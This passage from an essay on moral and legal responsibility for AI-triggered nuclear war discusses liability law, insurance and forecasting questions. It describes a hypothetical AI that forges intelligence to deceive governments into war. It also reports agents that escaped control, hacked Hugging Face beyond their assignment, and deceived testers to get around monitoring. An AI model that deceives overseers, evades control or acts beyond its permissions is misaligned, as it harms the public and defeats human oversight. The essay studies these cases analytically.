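Some philosophers accept that responsibility gaps exist but deny that they matter much. Matthias gives an example that doesn't involve machine learning, in which a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the rover falls into a hole. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, trace the problem to how we think about responsibility, not to advanced technology. Peter Königs has argued that autonomous robots do create gaps but that these need not be a problem. Champagne (2025), in *'Responsibility'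 plus 'Gap' equals 'Problem'*, replies that a gap that isn't a problem makes no more sense than a calamity that doesn't bother anyone.

Champagne's reply seems too quick, because people can regret a disaster without needing a culprit, as they do after an earthquake. But a responsibility gap would be hard to tolerate after a nuclear war. A society can absorb the loss of a rover, but it might not survive the war. Unlike an earthquake, the war would also happen partly because people chose to build the AI system.

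There may also be an objection that doesn't depend on finding a culprit afterwards. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) argues that when someone's life or liberty is at stake, respect for human dignity requires a moral agent to own the decision, even if a machine would decide correctly. A human gives the launch order in all four chains, so each would formally satisfy this requirement, but a leader with three minutes and no evidence except the model's report owns the decision only in a limited sense.

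### Many hands

Even without AI, blame is hard to assign when many people each contribute a little. Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) recounts one of her examples, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. So many programmers, managers and executives had worked on it that it was hard to say which of them was responsible.

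A warning model might have just as many contributors, including the people who labelled its training data, tested it, procured it and wrote the officers' procedures. *Uncovering the gap* (Llorca Albareda, 2025) argues that AI responsibility gaps always reduce either to the problem of many hands or to the question of whether a collective can itself be responsible.

Group decisions can produce a gap in responsibility even when everyone is careful. Suppose three generals will launch if a majority believes that an attack is under way and a majority believes that waiting would mean losing their missiles. The first general believes both claims, the second believes only the first claim, and the third believes only the second. Each claim has a majority, so the generals launch, although two of the three think a launch is unjustified.

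*Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) describes a proof by Braham and van Hees about decisions of this general kind. To avoid both responsibility gaps and what they call "fragmentation" of responsibility, a procedure must let one person determine the outcome. The American system comes close, because the president alone can order a nuclear launch. That makes it clear who decided, but it doesn't make the president responsible for the quality of the warning, which many people still handle.

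### The moral crumple zone

In practice, the blame often goes to whoever was nearest the failure, even if they had limited control over the technology. Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, but here a human protects the technology by absorbing the blame.

Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generators. Other readings misled the operators, who shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about problems with the plant's filters. Within two weeks of the accident, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming it mainly on human error.

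The second example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had four minutes and 20 seconds to understand what was happening before the crash. They pulled the nose up when they should have pushed it down. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice over and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on that plane. American news reports focused on the pilots.

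Elish objects to blaming only the operators, even if they made mistakes, when designers, managers and regulators had set up the situation. An autopilot can count as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified notice before handing over control, even though people are bad at taking over in an emergency. A contract for warning software could create the same problem by requiring an officer to confirm every report. If the software then helped set off a war, it would still have met its specification, and only the officer would count as having failed.

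Crumple zones don't always form. In the Therac-25 accidents, the operators had no way to see that anything was wrong, and investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the public heard about it. Elish expects crumple zones mainly after highly publicised accidents, when people settle on an explanation before the inquiry is finished. A nuclear war would be highly publicised, and the officers involved might not be alive to give their account.

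### A leader who reasonably believed the warning

Suppose the head of state asked whether a second system had confirmed the attack, and an officer truthfully said yes, not knowing that the same faulty model had processed the data from both systems. She had no good reason to doubt the report, so she can't be at fault for believing it.

However, she judged both that an attack was under way and that it was right to fire back. The model's error excuses only the first judgement. If killing millions of civilians in response to a real attack would have been wrong, it was also wrong in response to an imaginary one. Sparrow suggests that weapons of mass destruction are immoral partly because nobody who uses them takes responsibility for deciding who dies. Whether the leader is to blame may therefore depend less on the AI than on the ethics of nuclear retaliation, which people have disagreed about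 since 1945.

If retaliation would have been justified against a real attack, she is in some ways like Williams's lorry driver, who did nothing wrong but still has to answer for what happened. Unlike the driver, though, she meant to kill, so a closer comparison is a police officer who shoots a man holding a realistic toy gun. We might excuse the officer and still expect a much fuller account than we would from the driver. Her account would have to cover more than that night, since she may have spent years in office without changing the policy that left her so little time.

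### An AI system that intended the war

In the instigation chain, the AI system knew that the intercepts were forged and meant the war to happen. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over what an AI agent does autonomously, which makes it hard to blame any one of them. If the developer tested carefully and the operator didn't ask for anything like this, the system may be the only party that foresaw the war.

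*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) provides much of the case for taking the instigation system's responsibility seriously. It proposes three conditions for free will: the system acts on goals and beliefs, it has alternatives to choose from, and its goals and beliefs make the difference to what it does. A system meets these conditions if treating it as a choosing agent explains its behaviour clearly better than any other description. A chess computer doesn't meet them, since we can describe it just as well as a function from positions to moves. The instigation system probably does, because the obvious explanation of its forgeries is that it was trying to make each government expect an attack.

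On List's account, a system can have free will even if its underlying computations are deterministic, because a description of its goals and beliefs can leave several actions open even if a complete description of its circuits would leave only one. Free will doesn't require consciousness on this account either.

But List says that moral responsibility requires a capacity for moral thought as well as free will. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that part of this capacity requires only weak responsiveness to reasons, and that current language models arguably show some of this responsiveness already. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face noted that the attack was outside their assignment before carrying on, which offers some support. However, an agent can recognise that something is forbidden without understanding why it is wrong.

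Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that language models can't be morally responsible. Responsible agents must be able to make commitments and regard their actions as their own, so their thoughts must mean something to them and not just to observers. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature has malfunctioned but hasn't made a mistake, because the reading meant nothing to it. Keshet thinks the same is true of language models. They compute probabilities for the next piece of text and pick one at random according to those probabilities, which makes their output vary but doesn't make it a choice. On this view, responsibility stays with designers, deployers, users and institutions.

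Part of this argument is weak. List, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, points out that humans also consist of mindless parts, so a mechanical description of a system can't by itself rule out agency. Keshet assumes that in training, models only learn to predict human text and never sample their own output, but developers now also use reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to the results of its own attempts. That makes goal-directed behaviour less surprising, but doesn't show that anything matters to the system. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) finds a similar split across the literature, between those who think sufficiently complex organisation could be enough for moral agency and those who think current systems lack something moral agency requires, such as consciousness or moral understanding.

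Sparrow sees a separate difficulty with punishment, which he thinks must make the offender suffer, in a way that would horrify us if we later learned that the offender was innocent. In response to the related worry that penalties can't influence AI agents, *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that agents can be goal-directed in a purely behavioural sense, without fear or desire. If so, penalties might deter them. This is a good answer about deterrence, but it doesn't show that the system deserves the penalty. A government could delete the system that set off the disaster because it is dangerous, whether or not it deserves punishment.

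Blaming the system might be useful even if it isn't blameworthy. Altehenger and Menges argue for this, and Cokelet discusses their argument with the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi in *Should We Blame AI?* One risk is that people get angry at the system and never at the company. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* reports an experiment where people attributed more wrongness to an AI system when its failure involved a moral violation, but no more to the organisation, programmers or users behind it.

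The instigation system would probably count as an agent that chose the war, but its blameworthiness would remain in doubt. Neither conclusion does much to excuse the developer, because blaming one party needn't reduce the blame on another. Each member of a gang, for example, can be responsible for the whole robbery. A developer that released the system after seeing it deceive its testers would be to blame whether or not the system was too.

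### Moral luck

Suppose two countries buy the same warning model, and both defence ministers skip the same month of testing to save time. In the first country, sunlight strikes the clouds at an angle that the model misreads, and a nuclear war follows. In the second, sunlight never strikes the clouds at that angle, and the ministry retires the model after ten years without incident.

Moral luck occurs when something outside a person's control affects what that person is to blame for. The jammed button in Sartorio's second case was good moral luck for the negligent worker. The two ministers made the same decision with the same information, and neither controlled the clouds, so the control condition seems to imply that they are equally blameworthy. Yet almost everyone would condemn the first minister far more harshly, and many people would never hear of the second.

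A reasonable compromise is to separate how badly the ministers acted from how much they have to answer for. They were equally reckless, so they deserve the same criticism for skipping the tests. But only the first minister owes an explanation to the survivors of a war, much as the unlucky lorry driver, unlike an equally careful driver on the next street, owes one to the child's parents.

Criticising the lucky minister also has a practical benefit. Suppose skipping the tests carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of war. If people blame ministers only after a war, about 999 of every 1,000 who take this risk will escape criticism, and the other may die in the war before hearing any. If people blame ministers for skipping the tests, they can criticise all of them while there is still time to do the testing.

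## Who is legally liable

Statutes, treaties and insurance policies must define how closely an AI system has to be connected to a disaster. The usual wording, such as "materially contribute" or "directly or indirectly", is broad enough to cover most wars that an AI system might set off. Liability tends to fail for other reasons. A statute may exempt military systems, or it may list the ways the AI has to cause harm and leave out false alarms. A large enough war may also leave nobody to pay damages.

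### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, includes its definition of catastrophic risk. This is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a company's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of such a model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

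- gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The statute doesn't define "materially contribute". English courts have held since 1956 that a contribution is material if it is more than negligible. If California's courts read the phrase that way, it would cover some causes that fail the but-for test, such as the AI-run sensor that gives a false alarm along with two other sensors when two alarms are enough for a launch.

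The false-warning chain falls outside SB 53. A model that only classifies satellite and radar data isn't a frontier model. Even if the ministry had built its system on a large general-purpose model, misreading sensor data is not a crime, a cyberattack or an escape from human control. The definition does cover "expert-level" assistance in releasing a nuclear weapon, but that wording suggests technical help, not a false alarm. It also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", which might cover an American warning centre.

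The instigation chain fits much better, because the AI system evades its developer's control and planting forgeries in a government's files is a cyberattack. If the United States were one of the deceived states, the developer might argue that a lawful launch by the federal government caused the deaths. That argument looks weak, because neither the deception nor the rival's missiles were federal activity.

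SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered both chains. It applied to mass casualties from the "creation or use" of a nuclear weapon if a large AI model had "caused or materially enabled" them. A launch on a false alarm is a use of a nuclear weapon. SB 53 instead refers to expert help with a weapon's "creation or release". Its drafters were probably thinking of terrorists, but this wording leaves out a nuclear war started by a false alarm.

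New York's wording changed even more. The first draft of its RAISE Act, from March 2025, also used "caused or materially enabled". According to the New York State Senate text, harm by an "intervening human actor" would not count against a developer unless the developer's activities had made it "substantially easier or more likely". The version the legislature passed, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), set a stricter test for counting such harm against a developer. The developer's activities had to be a "substantial factor" in the harm, the human's conduct had to be "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities, and reasonable precautions had to have been capable of preventing or mitigating it. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls this standard narrower than California's.

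Under that clause, the developer in the false-warning chain would probably not have been liable. Its error was a substantial factor, and better testing might have caught it. But officers caught the false alarms of 1979 and 1983, so a launch seems a possible consequence of a false alarm but not a probable one. The instigation chain would have been even harder to bring under the act, because war is not a probable consequence of releasing an AI model. The clause made no exception for people whom the AI had deceived, but Hart and Honoré would say that a deceived leader's decision doesn't break the causal chain.

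New York has since removed the clause. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals the original article and replaces it with California's definition, including "materially contribute" and the same three routes to harm. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and keeps a provision under which a developer may still argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible.

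Neither state's law makes a developer pay for a catastrophe, so losing the clause matters less than it seems to. The definitions mainly determine which risks a company must plan for and which incidents it must report. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones if a large developer fails to publish or report what it should, makes misleading statements or ignores its own safety framework. The 2025 version of New York's law allowed up to $10 million and $30 million, and banned deploying any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California's lawmakers dropped liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise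 Institute, 2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

Survivors who wanted compensation would have to rely on older law, such as negligence. New York's act creates no private right to sue, but it doesn't take away claims under other laws.

The reporting duty in SB 53 also has a gap, because a loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without hurting anyone, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit deception and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the state said the incident fell below the reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In September, Newsom ordered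 state agencies to draft new safety rules, including a version of the "kill switch" from the bill he had vetoed (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act has the broadest causal wording. It defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" a person's death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Act doesn't specify how the AI must cause the harm, and "indirectly" appears to cover harm that comes about through a human decision. In draft guidance from 2025, the European Commission gave the example of an AI system that misreads a medical image and leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis.

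A missile-warning model that misreads a satellite image and misleads a president has the same structure. But the Act does not apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", so it does not cover the false-warning chain. It probably does cover the instigation chain if the system ran on a commercial general-purpose model sold in Europe, even though the victims were governments, because nobody had put the system into service for a military purpose. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Like the American laws, the Act can lead to fines but does not compensate anyone.

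| Text | Causal words | False-warning chain | Instigation chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | "caused or materially enabled" | Covered, if the model was large enough | Covered |
| RAISE as passed in 2025 | The same, with three conditions for human actors | Probably not, since a launch was not a probable consequence | Probably not, for the same reason |
| SB 53, and RAISE from 2027 | "materially contribute" | Not covered, since a false alarm is not a listed route | Covered |
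| EU AI Act | "directly or indirectly leads to" | Excluded as military | Covered, if the model was on the EU market |

### Easing the burden of proof

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is about compensation. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. That could still be very difficult with an opaque model, so the Directive lets courts presume some of it:

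- If the company fails to disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective. The same applies if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or malfunctioned obviously in ordinary use.
- If the product was defective and the damage is "of a kind typically consistent with the defect", the court presumes that the defect caused it.
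- If the claimant still faces "excessive difficulties, in particular due to technical or scientific complexity", the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, as long as the claimant shows that what is presumed is likely.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

Suppose a survivor of the false-warning war sues the company that sold the model. Reporting several hundred missiles that do not exist is a very obvious malfunction. It is less clear whether death in a nuclear war is "typically consistent" with a false alarm. False alarms are serious because they could start a nuclear war, but none has ever led to a nuclear strike. The third presumption would probably help more, because the model is opaque and the war may have destroyed its logs. The survivor would then need to show only that the error likely caused the launch, and the company would have to prove that it did not,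 perhaps with evidence that a general was about to launch anyway.

The Directive also doesn't reduce a company's liability when someone else's act contributed to the damage. The head of state's order therefore wouldn't reduce what the company owed, though the company could still deny that its defect was a cause. The Directive has no general exclusion for military products. But a ministry that wrote its own software may fall outside it because the ministry sold nothing, and a company can avoid liability if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. In the crisis-advice chain, there may be no defect, since a program can recommend escalation from accurate facts while working as its makers intended.

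The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made causation easier to prove in negligence claims. It withdrew the proposal in 2025.

American law is much less favourable to victims of military systems. On 3 July 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard, after its crew mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing. Relatives sued the government and companies that had helped build Aegis. In 1992 a federal appeals court dismissed the claims, holding that the government owes no duty of care to people it attacks in combat, even by mistake, and that allowing suits against the contractors would defeat the purpose of that rule. In a separate 1988 case, the Supreme Court held that a military contractor isn't liable for a design if the government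 approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that the contractor knew about and the government didn't.

Courts have since disagreed about how far contractors' protection in combat extends. But the 1988 rule gives the developer of a warning model a good reason to tell the ministry everything it knows about false alarms, because it could lose the defence if it withheld that information.

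### California's case against OpenAI

The first large test of foreseeability for an AI system that acted against its developer's wishes is a lawsuit over a hack. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI deliberately left out safeguards during testing, ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped, and learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. The complaint also attributes the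 attack to a company culture that put growth ahead of safety.

The complaint cites unpredictability as evidence against OpenAI, alleging that the company was "well aware" that its models do not behave predictably and can act destructively and deceptively. It also dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and refers to "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face", which names the company as the cause and treats the agents as its tools.

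OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). This may be a fair complaint about selective enforcement, but it does little to rebut foreseeability, because if every lab knew about the problem, OpenAI did too. The number of earlier incidents could also matter. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports an allegation that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had disclosed only 27 publicly.

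The suit is less than three weeks old, and no court has ruled on its claims. Bonta wants orders to stop the alleged practices, restitution, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 from each of the two defendants for each violation. The total penalties depend on what the court counts as a violation. They would come to about $3.5 million if it counted each of the roughly 700 attacking agents once per defendant, but could be much higher if it counted every customer who had relied on a misleading safety claim.

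The nuisance claim is probably the most important part for catastrophic risk. Bonta argues that OpenAI's practices endanger the public now, so the state doesn't have to wait for a disaster before asking a court to intervene.

### Does a state answer for its AI system's error?

In all four chains, the party that did the most damage is a state. The standard rules are the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. A state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. It must then make full reparation for the injury "caused by" the wrongful act. The Commission's commentary says that causation in fact is necessary but not enough, because some injury is too remote to require reparation. It mentions directness, foreseeability and proximity as possible tests, and says the right one may vary with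 the rule the state broke.

The International Court of Justice used a more definite phrase in Congo v. Uganda, its 2022 ruling on what Uganda owed for invading and occupying parts of the Democratic Republic of the Congo between 1998 and 2003. The court required a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury. Congo had claimed more than $11 billion, and the court awarded $325 million. It rejected a claim for damage to Congo's economy as a whole because Congo had not shown such a nexus. But the court reversed the burden of proof for injuries in Ituri, a district that Uganda had occupied. Uganda had a duty to prevent violence there by anyone, so it had to show that a particular injury was not caused by its failure to prevent it.

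Under these rules, the launching state in the false-warning chain is responsible whether or not an AI system can act on its behalf. The head of state and the armed forces are organs of the state, so the launch is the state's own act. The 2001 Articles list six circumstances that can excuse a breach, including self-defence and force majeure, but honest mistake isn't one of them. Self-defence requires an armed attack, and here there was none. Some international lawyers think a reasonable mistake should excuse the state, but the court has required the state that used force to show that an attack took place.

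Force majeure is no better as a defence, because it covers only events that make it materially impossible to obey the law. The false report made it frightening to hold fire, but not impossible. A state also can't rely on force majeure if it accepted the risk of the situation arising, and a government that connects an AI model to its warning centre has arguably accepted that risk.

The instigation chain is different because a private company operates the AI system. Under the Articles, private conduct counts as a state's own only in limited circumstances, mainly when the state directs or controls it. The company's home state could still be responsible for failing to warn other states. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. In the Corfu Channel case, the court held that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships. It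 ordered Albania to pay for the damage, even though the court never established who had laid the mines. By analogy, a government that knew an AI system on its territory was forging evidence of an attack, and told nobody, could owe compensation for the war. If it didn't know, the claim would be much weaker. The state that launched first would remain responsible for that launch, even though the AI had deceived it.

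A state that bombs its rival's data centres is responsible for the raid, and the dispute would be about how far its responsibility extends. The rival's retaliation is a fairly direct result. Nuclear strikes three weeks later are a less direct result, and famine in a neutral country is less direct still, though foreseeable.

Such a claim might never reach a court, since most nuclear-armed states have not accepted the International Court of Justice's general jurisdiction. Iran sued the United States there over Flight 655, and the two settled in 1996. The United States paid $61.8 million to the families of Iranian victims without accepting legal responsibility.

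### How insurers decide in advance

Insurance contracts have to settle which cause counts before any loss occurs. For a long time they relied on courts to identify the "proximate" cause, which in insurance law means the dominant one. In 1915 a German submarine torpedoed a British merchant ship, which reached the harbour at Le Havre and sank there days later after a gale and repeated groundings. Its insurance covered ordinary dangers of the sea but excluded the consequences of hostilities. The ship had never been out of danger since it was hit, so the House of Lords held in 1918 that the torpedo was the proximate cause and the insurer owed the owners nothing.

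A court using that approach might decide that the trigger of the false-warning chain, the software's error, was the proximate cause of a factory burning down, rather than the means. Many modern policies rule this out. The standard American commercial property form excludes loss that war or a nuclear hazard causes "directly or indirectly", even if other causes contribute "concurrently or in any sequence". A common clause in marine policies excludes losses that nuclear weapons cause or contribute to. Wording like this excludes losses from all four wars because of their means, whatever set them off, so nobody has to decide whether the AI was the main cause.

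Less complete insurance wording led to litigation over NotPetya, malware that spread in June 2017 from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world. The United States and several allies attributed it to Russia's military. The malware disabled tens of thousands of computers at the drug company Merck, which claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance. The insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded loss from "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents.

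A New Jersey judge ruled for Merck in December 2021, and an appeals court agreed in May 2023. The appeals court said the exclusion required some military action, and an attack on a commercial company's accounting software did not qualify, even if a government was behind it. Courts also read exclusions narrowly because insurers write them. About $700 million was still in dispute when the parties settled in January 2024, shortly before the state's highest court was due to hear the case.

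So the attack's Russian origin wasn't enough to bring it within the exclusion. The insurers' wording suggested conventional military action, and the court held them to it. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, had already told its members in 2022 to write clearer terms. From March 2023, their specialised cyber policies had to exclude losses from war and from state-backed cyberattacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function, and set out how the parties would decide whether a state was responsible.

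In the instigation chain, the forged intercepts arrive through a cyberattack with no state behind it, so an exclusion for state-backed attacks wouldn't apply. A cyber policy might therefore cover a defence contractor's costs of cleaning up its computers, while the war exclusion ruled out cover for everything that happened after the first launch. Since January 2026, American insurers have also been able to use standard clauses that exclude harm arising out of generative AI. Insurers and policyholders might also dispute whether those clauses apply to a missile-warning classifier, since it doesn't generate content.

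### What liability can do before a war

After a global nuclear war, a judgment against an AI developer would probably be worthless. Many claimants, witnesses and judges would be dead, and the company's assets are mostly shares, contracts and data centres, which depend on a working economy for their value. Even if the courts survived, no company could pay. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, have less than $1 trillion in capital between them, and a war could easily do $10 trillion of damage.

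This also weakens deterrence. Suppose a $100 million check on a model would lower the probability of a $10 trillion war by one in 20,000. The check is worth $500 million to society. But a developer worth $500 billion can't lose more than that, so the check would reduce its expected liability by at most $25 million. If liability were its only reason to run the check, it would skip it. The real incentive may be weaker still, because a war that destroyed the company would leave nothing for a court to take. Insurers won't make up the difference by demanding better testing, because their exclusions mean they wouldn't pay for the war either.

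The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts should award extra damages in smaller cases, where the company can pay, to reflect the much larger harm it risked. If a type of fault led to 1,000 caught false alarms for every war, charging developers $10 billion for each false alarm would cost them as much on average as paying for a war that did $10 trillion in damage. But the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, and a false alarm that officers catch in six minutes may have injured nobody. A legislature would probably have to create the charge, and someone would have to estimate the ratio of false alarms to wars, which nobody knows.

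Other legal tools don't depend on anyone being able to pay. A court can order a company to stop a dangerous test, as California is asking a court to do. From January, New York will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Both states allow only 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In the instigation chain, an early report that the system had deceived its own developer might reach officials before the first forged intercept did. These laws require no equivalent report in the false-warning chain, so a defence ministry would have to require one by contract, for example by making the supplier report every false alarm and pay for each one.

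## Rules that forecasting questions use

Like insurers, people who write forecasting questions must decide in advance which events will count. Few of their rules deal well with a war set off by AI. Depending on the wording, the same war could settle a question about AI catastrophe as yes, no, half or not applicable.

### One war under two headings

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, the 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 89 experts. They estimated the chances that nuclear weapons and AI would each kill more than 10 percent of humanity within five years.

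The nuclear question covers deaths of which nuclear weapons are the "direct or proximate cause", including deaths from nuclear winter. Under its version of the but-for test, nuclear weapons are a proximate cause of an event if it would not have happened, or would have been extremely unlikely, without their substantial involvement within the previous year.

The tournament applied the same test to AI. According to *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), it attributed an extinction to AI if the extinction would not have happened, or would have been extremely unlikely, without the substantial involvement of AI in the year before. The question about 10 percent of humanity presumably used the same definition.

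So if the war in the false-warning chain killed enough people, it would count under both headings, because both the nuclear weapons and the AI model's report were necessary for it. Some participants evidently had such wars in mind, because Hadshar lists nuclear weapons among the ways they thought AI might cause a catastrophe.

The phrase "extremely unlikely" can give inconsistent results in the crisis-advice chain. Suppose AI advice raises the chance of nuclear war from 2 to 6 percent in one crisis and from 30 to 90 percent in another. The advice triples the risk in both crises, so its attributable fraction is 67 percent in each. But without the AI, the first war was arguably extremely unlikely, at 2 percent, while the second, at 30 percent, was not. The rule could therefore count the first war as an AI catastrophe but not the second, only because the second crisis was already more dangerous.

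The nuclear question also suggests applying the test by imagining that the weapons had failed unexpectedly. If the event would have been about as likely anyway, the weapons were not a proximate cause. This works for a bomb because a bomb that fails does nothing, but it doesn't work for an AI warning model whose failure started the war. For that model, the test has to ask what would have happened if it had gone silent. Even that is not quite the same as removing the model, because a government whose warning screens go dark in a crisis might conclude that its rival has attacked its satellites.

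The meaning of "substantial involvement" is also unclear when states go to war over AI. The rival's programme is a but-for cause of the war, and it was running on the day of the air raid, but it contributed only by frightening another country's leaders. Forecasters could reasonably disagree about whether that counts as substantial involvement.

### Intentions, officials and panels

For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. They asked what events would change each person's estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, then turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Several of these questions would apply to an AI-triggered war, but their criteria for AI's role differ widely.

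Question CX50 came from an expert worried about, among other things, "war caused by AI systems". The finished version requires that AI systems cause more than a million deaths within a year, and that a panel finds that the people with at least nominal control over the AI's decisions did not intend those deaths. It doesn't mention war. In the false-warning chain, the head of state intended to kill people in the rival country but not at home, and nobody intended the famine. The war could therefore qualify on the deaths at home and from famine alone.

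CX50 also requires a panel to find, within two years of the disaster, that the world's response has cut the chance of a similar one by less than 10 percent. If the survivors banned AI from warning centres and the ban worked, the question would resolve no, even though AI had caused the war. Readers will therefore misread the answer if they think the question asks only whether AI will kill a million people. The condition suits the question's purpose, which was to find out what would make forecasters more worried about extinction. Eight superforecasters as a group rated CX50 the most informative of the questions they compared, largely because of one forecaster's rating.

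HB30 relies on officials' statements. It can resolve yes if a nuclear power has a malfunction in its weapons control system, or launches a weapon, and a current or former official says that an AI system created or contracted by that government caused it. This is easy to check, but it can let one official decide the outcome, and that official may have reasons to blame the software or protect it. HB30 can also resolve yes without any incident if an official says that the country has put AI into its nuclear control system or launch protocol, or plans to. Anthony Cotton's 2024 remarks about using AI to help leaders make sense of data come close to meeting this condition, depending on whether analysis counts as part of the "control system".

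In HS40, a panel must conclude that a disaster would not have occurred "in the absence of AI systems". This is a but-for test that compares what happened with a world without any AI, rather than one in which the AI worked properly. The disaster must cause $10 billion of damage or 1,000 deaths, and a large company must have caused it through AI that the company uses, which excludes a defence ministry's warning model. The instigation chain could qualify, but HS40 also requires a second disaster of the same general type within five years, so a nuclear war would have to be followed by another nuclear war or something similar.

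PV50 requires that an AI system be "the cause" of 100 deaths or more than $1 billion of damage, and that later analyses be unable to blame the incident "entirely" on human error or malice. The second condition is easy to meet if analysts count a model's mistake as its own, but almost impossible if they think all responsibility for AI belongs to people, because they can then trace every misreading to a careless engineer or a hurried buyer. Even if an incident met both conditions, the question would resolve no unless the researcher Chris Olah, or a successor, also thought that a full understanding of how the largest models work was out of reach for the next decade.

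JC70 concerns biological war and specifies where AI must enter the causal chain. A war counts only if a state kills at least 100,000 people with a contagious weapon and AI "played a major role in the development" of that weapon. The war would not count if a false AI warning led a government to release a pathogen that its scientists had made without AI.

Editing can also remove causal detail from a question. The prompt for HN70 was about deaths due to an AI system "from an unforeseen accident or malicious actor". The finished question requires only that AI be "the cause of death" of 10,000 people within a year. It gives no rule for when AI counts as the cause of a death that a nuclear weapon also caused.

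One question, ZA50, avoids most of these difficulties by not mentioning harm. It resolves yes if, by 2050, developers try to disable one of their own models that cost at least $5 million, after it shows one of several kinds of power-seeking behaviour, such as hacking on its own initiative. These conditions appear to have been met already, because OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 and OpenAI deactivated the main model involved. In the instigation chain, ZA50 could resolve before the war if the developer caught its system forging intercepts and tried to shut it down.

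### Splitting the result or choosing one cause

On Manifold, where people bet mostly with play money, anyone can write a question, and whoever wrote it usually decides how it resolves. As a result, the questions are more varied but less carefully worded.

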